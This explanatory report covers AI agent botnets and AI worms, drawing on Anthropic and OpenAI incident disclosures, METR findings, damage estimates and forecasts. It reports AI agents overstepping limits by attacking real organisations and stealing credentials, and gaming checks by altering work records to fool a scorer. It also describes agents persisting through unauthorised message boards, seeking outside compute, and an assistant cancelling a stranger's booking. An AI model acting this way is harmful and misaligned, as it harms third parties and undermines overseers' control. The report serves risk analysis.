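After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar behaviour. It described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) and added a fourth in September. In all four, Anthropic had told Claude to break into a fictional target inside a simulation that was supposed to have no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the internet connection open, and Claude attacked real organisations.

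The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with the same name as its fictional target, recognised the company was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, but stopped when it realised the company had nothing to do with the exercise. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

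Anthropic at first thought these incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in September, after rerunning Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with clearer evidence that the targets were real. The model wrote more often that it might do harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had recklessly pursued their tasks despite the risk of harm.

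It found no attempt by the agents to hide what they had done, no coordination between them and no goal beyond the assigned task. Each run involved a single copy of Claude. In the three incidents that Anthropic reported in July, Claude also did not try to copy itself elsewhere. These findings don't cover an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

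OpenAI's agents had gone further by trying to alter the records of their own work. They succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined. They mostly did so to fool the scorer, and Greenblatt writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The first three incidents took place in six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic recreated a similar situation, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Most tasks give an agent no reason to attack a stranger's computer, but a few give it a strong one, so a single figure for a model's propensity means little without a description of the situation.

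### Could agents keep it going?

Before any of these incidents became public, METR had studied a related danger, a "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people's knowledge. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it found that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.

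METR had an ordinary motive in mind, which is that extra computing power would often help an agent complete its task. Developers train agents to complete tasks by whatever means the agents find, and they usually limit the computing power an agent can use. *Landmark new METR report* (Wiblin, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use another AI model through an account that had no credit left. It searched the internet for a free model and used that instead. This was harmless, but nobody had suggested that the agent look for outside computing power.

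METR thought agents could start a small deployment but would struggle to keep it hidden if anyone investigated. They would have to avoid serious mistakes for weeks, and in METR's tests they made obvious ones. A METR tester who spent three weeks at Anthropic found that its best internal models did little better than chance at telling good strategies from bad. The tester expected a misbehaving agent there to be caught within days or at most weeks.

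The Hugging Face breach came a few months later and involved newer models. In one way it makes METR's conclusion look too reassuring, because agents had been using unauthorised message boards inside OpenAI since May. When OpenAI rebuilt the affected system in early July, it deleted an earlier board without realising its importance, and the agents set up another within days. But they lasted mainly because nobody was looking closely. One team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who handled the July outage didn't know what it meant. OpenAI had also not applied its main monitoring system to these tests, which it says would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. Once OpenAI investigated, it traced the intrusion within a day. So the agents were persistent, but they had not shown that they could survive when people were trying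 to stop them.

### Means to an end, or human error?

Some people see these incidents as early signs of something much like the botnet scenario. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, expects more capable agents to increasingly invent their own ways to communicate and form improvised groups, and he worries that this could also help them develop their own goals. One of the METR investigators, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the breach a major warning shot that might be the last.

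On this view, an AI could build a botnet without wanting one for its own sake, if it had a hard task, a reason to think more computers would help and a habit of not giving up. The breach provides some support for this, because OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and login details that might be useful to the group. Stolen computing power would be useful in the same way.

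Others put more weight on what people did. OpenAI gave its agents a hacking test with impossible tasks, removed safeguards and used a model it had trained to work with other agents. OpenAI thinks the agents began sending unauthorised messages because they generalised from that training. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical report, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

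Cal Newport's *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* gives the least dramatic explanation. He argues that small departures from the original goal add up over the thousands of steps in an agent's loop, and he blames the companies for running such programs unsupervised. On 1 September, after reading METR's findings, he wrote a correction about the many hundreds of independent loops. He added that the model's training in cooperation made the messages less surprising. The correction is right about how OpenAI launched the agents, but it leaves out how much PHASEONE[big] then organised them.

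The telephone comparison doesn't fit the breach very well, because the agents expected a particular kind of check and worked for days on ways to get past it, rather than drifting at random. Newport is more convincing when he warns against reading too much into the agents' written reasoning, since models sometimes produce explanations that have little to do with how they reached an answer, and they have learned from many stories about rebellious machines. But this warning applies to innocent explanations too. Anthropic accepted Claude's statements that it was in a simulation, and had to revise its assessment when experiments on the model's behaviour suggested otherwise.

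Behaviour is therefore the better guide, and so far agents have been seen trying to persist only to get a task done. The agents on the wiki saved their notes, and the agent that founded OpenAI's message board handed its work to a successor. But OpenAI doesn't report that any agent copied its model to a captured server, and the main board grew much quieter after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 and 13 July. We don't know what they would have done if they had expected a copy on someone else's machine to improve their scores. An agent that protects its notes because the task requires them might try to keep itself running for the same reason. A task that lasted for months would give it a much stronger incentive to do so than a test that ends in a few days.

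An AI agent can exploit a flaw in a system even when its task doesn't involve hacking. In a case that became public in August 2026, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. It found a flaw in the booking system and, without being told to, used it to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, without saying how, it cancelled a stranger's place, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*.

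### When a person supplies the motive

The botnet threat doesn't depend on misaligned AI, because obedient agents could run a botnet for a criminal. Carbonato's operators told their agents to keep access to the machines they had captured, a goal that seems to be missing from the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expects attackers to deliberately build groups of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face, and to improve them for such attacks. Better alignment would help only if it made agents refuse to take part.

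However, criminals have worse models. In July, Epoch AI judged that open-weight models did not yet have the hacking ability of the models behind the breach. It cited estimates that GLM-5.2 fell between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic had released four to seven months before it. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to catch up soon.

An operation that began by accident inside an AI company could start with the best models and plenty of computing power, and there would be no criminal to arrest. But one company would own the computers, hold the records and be able to switch everything off, at least until the agents had a working copy somewhere else.

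## How much damage could it do?

A botnet of AI agents could run for years and cost its victims little more than electricity, or it could wipe thousands of computers in a day. The damage depends more on what the agents do with the machines they control than on how many agents there are. The table gives a scale of outcomes, with rough orders of magnitude for the damage.

| Outcome | Rough size of the damage | What it needs that nobody has yet shown |
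|---|---|---|
| Nuisance and stolen computing power | Thousands to millions of dollars a year | Very little |
| Large-scale crime | Up to hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Agents that often succeed against monitored networks and can turn access into money |
| Disruption like that of the 2017 worms | $1 billion to $100 billion | A way into very common software, or much faster spread between dissimilar machines |
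| Lasting loss of control over parts of the internet | Hard to price | Agents that replace lost machines faster than defenders can clean them |
| Catastrophe | Deaths on the scale of a major natural disaster | Control of essential services in many places at once, or a war that starts by mistake |

### Stolen computing power and crime

Attackers are already trying for the mildest outcome. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes an agent that hijacks exposed AI models and was recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. It is apparently the same agent that Symantec's honeypot recorded.

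If an hour on a GPU is worth $2, a botnet that held 100 GPUs for a year would cost their owners about $1.75 million. Even the 10,000 H100 equivalents that METR imagined in 2024 would come to about $175 million a year. That would be a huge theft, but WannaCry did several times more damage. To do more harm, the agents would have to use the computing power against someone.

Crime is the obvious use, and it now takes much less skill. In an earlier RAND study, novices and more technical people had eight hours to work on a set of hacking exercises with help from the leading chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder exercises. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved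 each one in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

The title slightly overstates what the test showed. The researchers ran the agent themselves, using prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and stepped in when a process hung. It's reasonable to infer that a beginner could have done the same. But the exercises ended once the agent had solved them, whereas a criminal still has to find something worth stealing and get paid for it. The targets also had no defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think such exercises are becoming too easy to be informative, and want future tests to include people who can detect an attack and respond.

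One model also saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target. If a company only partly cleans up after a break-in, the next one may therefore be cheaper to carry out.

### What the 2017 worms cost

Damage in the middle of the scale has precedents. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of economic damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. Dubber and Lazar put the total for the two at $14 billion. Halstead and Righetti found many published estimates of worm damage unreliable, so a gap of this size isn't surprising. They think these two attacks may still be the most expensive in history.

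Whether that counts as catastrophic depends on the threshold used. California's frontier AI law sets it at $1 billion of economic harm, roughly what WannaCry caused. OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion of damage, ten times the estimated damage from NotPetya.

Both worms could have done much more damage. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that halted the attack after seven hours. NotPetya's designers tried to limit the damage to Ukraine, although it spread well beyond. Halstead and Righetti think that, with only modest changes to the code, each attack could plausibly have cost around $100 billion at worst.

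### Why reach is a poor guide to harm

WannaCry infected about 300,000 computers and locked people's files, causing an average of roughly $3,300 in damage per machine. Mirai captured about as many devices, but most of their owners could go on using them, and the websites it attacked could recover once the flood of traffic stopped. The main difference between the two was the payload, the part of the malware that does what the attacker wants once it is inside.

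Between 1998 and 2005, lone hackers regularly released worms that infected anything from thousands to tens of millions of machines. Some, such as Melissa in 1999, clogged networks with traffic but left data intact. Halstead and Righetti expect these worms to do less lasting harm than worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, because victims can recover more quickly. They expect the same of worms that only build botnets, though a botnet could still cause expensive damage by flooding the right target with traffic.

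A botnet of AI agents that only kept itself going would probably rank near the bottom of the damage scale, however many machines it held. Its operator could make it considerably more damaging by giving it a destructive purpose. Adaptable agents might also do more harm per machine than WannaCry did, because they could work out which files or systems mattered most to each victim, though nobody has measured the difference.

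### Two ways to a worm that costs billions

WannaCry and NotPetya spread so fast because they used what Halstead and Righetti call an "elite exploit", one that works on more than 10 million systems, needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker a high degree of control. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the National Security Agency's exploits in April 2017, and attackers used them in both worms within about two months. Few people can make a destructive worm because developing an elite exploit is much harder than any other part of making one.

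An AI worm could spread without a weakness shared by many machines if it found a different one on each, as the Toronto worm did, but this takes time. Zhou and Freeman think a population of small models that copied themselves between household devices might double only every few days. At three days per doubling, one infected device would take about 55 days to become 300,000, even if nobody removed any of them. Starting with 1,000 infected devices, it would take about 25 days. Defenders would therefore have weeks to react if they noticed the worm, compared with hours for WannaCry.

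Alternatively, AI could help someone develop an elite exploit and put it in an ordinary worm. Halstead and Righetti studied only this possibility, and deliberately left out worms whose agents change their own code after release. Their figures therefore aren't estimates of the damage from a botnet of AI agents. Judging by those figures, though, AI could make another NotPetya more likely even without such a botnet.

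Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. They asked what would happen if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work, and compared this with a world in which AI stopped improving. In the median answer, the chance of at least one worm doing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti also modeled the risk from the first major attack alone, and estimated the increase at $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

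Each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, who disagreed about much of the detail, including how willing states would be to release a worm. Willingness matters a great deal once many people have the ability. The survey's estimates put the number of individual professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so a quarter of them would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. If each had an independent chance w of releasing a worm in a given year, the chance that at least one of m people did so would be

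P = 1 − (1 − w)ᵐ

If w were one in 10,000, the chance of a worm that year would be about 22% with 2,500 capable people and 92% with 25,000. Nobody knows the true value of w, but the calculation shows why a skill that five or so leading states have kept mostly to themselves becomes far more dangerous when thousands of other people acquire it.

The respondents assumed that the model had open weights and no safeguards. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either keeping the model behind a provider's service, with refusals and other protections, or giving trusted defenders a four-month head start would reduce the risk. Several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough.

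### From lasting nuisance to catastrophe

Lasting loss of control would mean that agents nobody could remove controlled some share of the world's computers. Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, expects that a rogue AI will soon be able to spread its weights across thousands of machines, leaving people with no way to switch it off, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. His organisation's experiment didn't test whether copies could survive once people started looking for them.

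Researchers who study highly autonomous cyber agents are more cautious. They consider self-sustaining rogue agents more speculative than agents that states and criminals use as tools. They picture something like a botnet that runs on AI chips, which they expect would be extremely hard to eliminate once it had spread around the world. But early rogue agents might fail because they couldn't get enough money or computing power to keep running. Later ones might survive in small numbers, with the authorities limiting them much as police limit cybercrime. The researchers worry most about rogue agents that learn to improve themselves continually, or that find a weak or hostile government to shelter them.

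Dubber and Lazar believe that military AI cyber agents could do harm on the order of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people. They take their definition of a catastrophe from Richard Posner, who places that tsunami near the bottom of the range. Their view rests partly on the fact that states would build these agents to threaten other countries' electricity, fuel and water, which is a powerful means of coercion. Smaller states might also want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys their government or cuts them off. In an arms race, states might deploy such weapons before testing them properly.

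Dubber and Lazar add that software doesn't run out of fuel or ammunition. A rogue drone can do only so much damage before it does, and they compare it to an industrial accident. A rogue cyber agent could copy itself to other networks, and people would have to find every copy. They think eliminating it completely might require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

This is a much better explanation of why such a weapon might be hard to remove than of how it would kill so many people. An agent can keep running on thousands of neglected servers without being able to operate a water plant. Halstead and Righetti note that attacks on critical infrastructure require a much broader set of abilities than releasing a destructive worm. A botnet of small models would be especially far from having those abilities, because small models still make mistakes when they have to combine many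 steps.

Dubber and Lazar also recommend that operators of water and energy systems be able to run them by hand and keep critical records in a form that no computer intruder can reach. With these precautions, losing the computers would be expensive and unpleasant but much less likely to be deadly. Many operators don't have these safeguards, mostly because of the cost.

A war could kill far more people than the cyberattack that started it. Governments have been reluctant to escalate over cyberattacks, and none treated NotPetya as a reason to go to war. The greater danger is probably an accident in which an agent gets into military computers that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. During a crisis, the military that owns them might mistake the intrusion for preparation for a first strike and have very little time to check. Senior US commanders consider the cyber threat to their nuclear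 control systems small because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected, but modernisation is likely to connect more of it.

### Whom would governments blame?

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times. Participants played the US president's senior national security advisers and had to recommend a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

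The participants wanted very different responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else, and these responses were incompatible. For example, removing a rogue AI from computers around the world might require China's cooperation, which would be much harder to get after retaliating against China for the attack. The participants therefore thought it was very important to find out quickly who was responsible.

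Many participants in the exercise thought that current capabilities would be inadequate, and that an effective response might be almost impossible if a rogue AI really was behind the attack. They were pessimistic partly because the scenario began with agents that had already spread very widely. The exercise didn't test how likely agents are to get that far. Participants prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written before a crisis.

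The finding about blame also applies to smaller incidents. Hugging Face didn't know at first whose agents had broken in, even though the agents had left tens of thousands of messages and the company they belonged to was willing to say they were its own. A botnet of stolen machines in many countries would be harder to trace to its operator.

### Why the damage might stay small

People who expect less damage usually argue that agents looking for easy machines would get into the worst-protected networks first. Ordinary ransomware gangs already attack many of those networks. A company or a town council might suffer badly, but society has coped with such attacks for years. On this view, a self-spreading AI worm would cause some embarrassment and some large bills, and most people would soon forget it.

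Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared the laboratory targets to "soft jelly". He said the results might look "far less scary" on a real company's network with even moderate monitoring, as Futurism reports. RAND's researchers had a similar concern about their own exercises.

Sceptics also point out that an agent running small models on stolen hardware couldn't keep pace with the leading laboratories, because it would have a tiny fraction of their computing power and, unlike them, couldn't train better models. If defenders had access to the laboratories' best systems, the agent would tend to fall further behind the defenders.

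Others reply that a criminal could give the agents malicious goals, that the agents might steal computing power from whole data centres, and that open models keep improving. The improvement in open models is well documented. The claim about data centres is much more speculative, because data centres have better security than most targets and nobody has shown a botnet of agents taking one over.

Another problem with the argument about weak networks is that the worst-protected organisations aren't always the least important. Hospitals and regional utilities often run old software, have few security staff and can't easily switch off a system to patch it. Other organisations depend on them, so a failure at one can spread. An attack that resembled ordinary ransomware at each hospital could do much more harm if it hit hundreds of them in the same week.

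### When might a worm appear?

Published forecasts are about different events, and only one of those in the table is about a worm actually getting loose.

| Who | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and Freeman | Small models can copy themselves across devices in simplified tests | End of 2026, at the historical rate of progress |
| A commenter on an internet forum | Self-spreading AI worms appear in the wild | 20% by the end of 2026, 80% by the end of 2027 |
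| An extrapolation from trends in task length | Agents can run long cyber operations without people | Late 2028 to spring 2030 |
| Superforecasters surveyed by Halstead and Righetti | AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop elite exploits | 2029 (median) |
| Experts in the same survey | The same | 2031 (median) |

Zhou and Freeman add that small models may be able to spread this way soon after they pass the tests. In their experiments, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reported this as a warning about gadgets such as smart televisions and ovens. To spread, a model would have to break into each device as well as run on its processor, and someone would still have to release it.

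The extrapolation uses the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. If the length is now h, doubles every d months and has to reach H, the wait in months is

t = d × log₂(H / h)

METR found that GPT-5.2, from December 2025, could complete half of the software tasks that take a professional about six and a half hours, and that the length of tasks AI could complete had been doubling every seven months. At that rate, AI would reach tasks that take a month of work, or about 192 hours, in 34 months, in late 2028. For hacking tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute found that AI could complete tasks of 80 minutes in 2025 and that this length was doubling every eight months, so AI would reach month-long tasks in the spring of 2030. At 80% reliability, GPT-5.2 could complete software tasks of only 55 minutes, which would delay the late 2028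 date to mid-2030.

The threshold of a month is a guess. A botnet might need only its orchestrator to meet it, since the sub-agents could work on much shorter tasks, and an operation with a person in charge might not need any agent that meets it. Forecasts based on the models of 2025 are also out of date. Halstead and Righetti now consider both of their survey's dates conservative, because respondents gave them before Anthropic's Claude Mythos greatly improved on earlier models at developing exploits. They can't rule out that a model as capable as Mythos, with open weights and no safeguards, would already meet their definition.

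The forum commenter's percentages are a personal opinion, not based on a model or survey. None of the attacks reported by early December 2026 clearly fits the description. The commenter expects such a worm to be mostly a curiosity when it appears. They think it will be a major hassle for the networks it hits, but perhaps not much costlier than conventional attacks.
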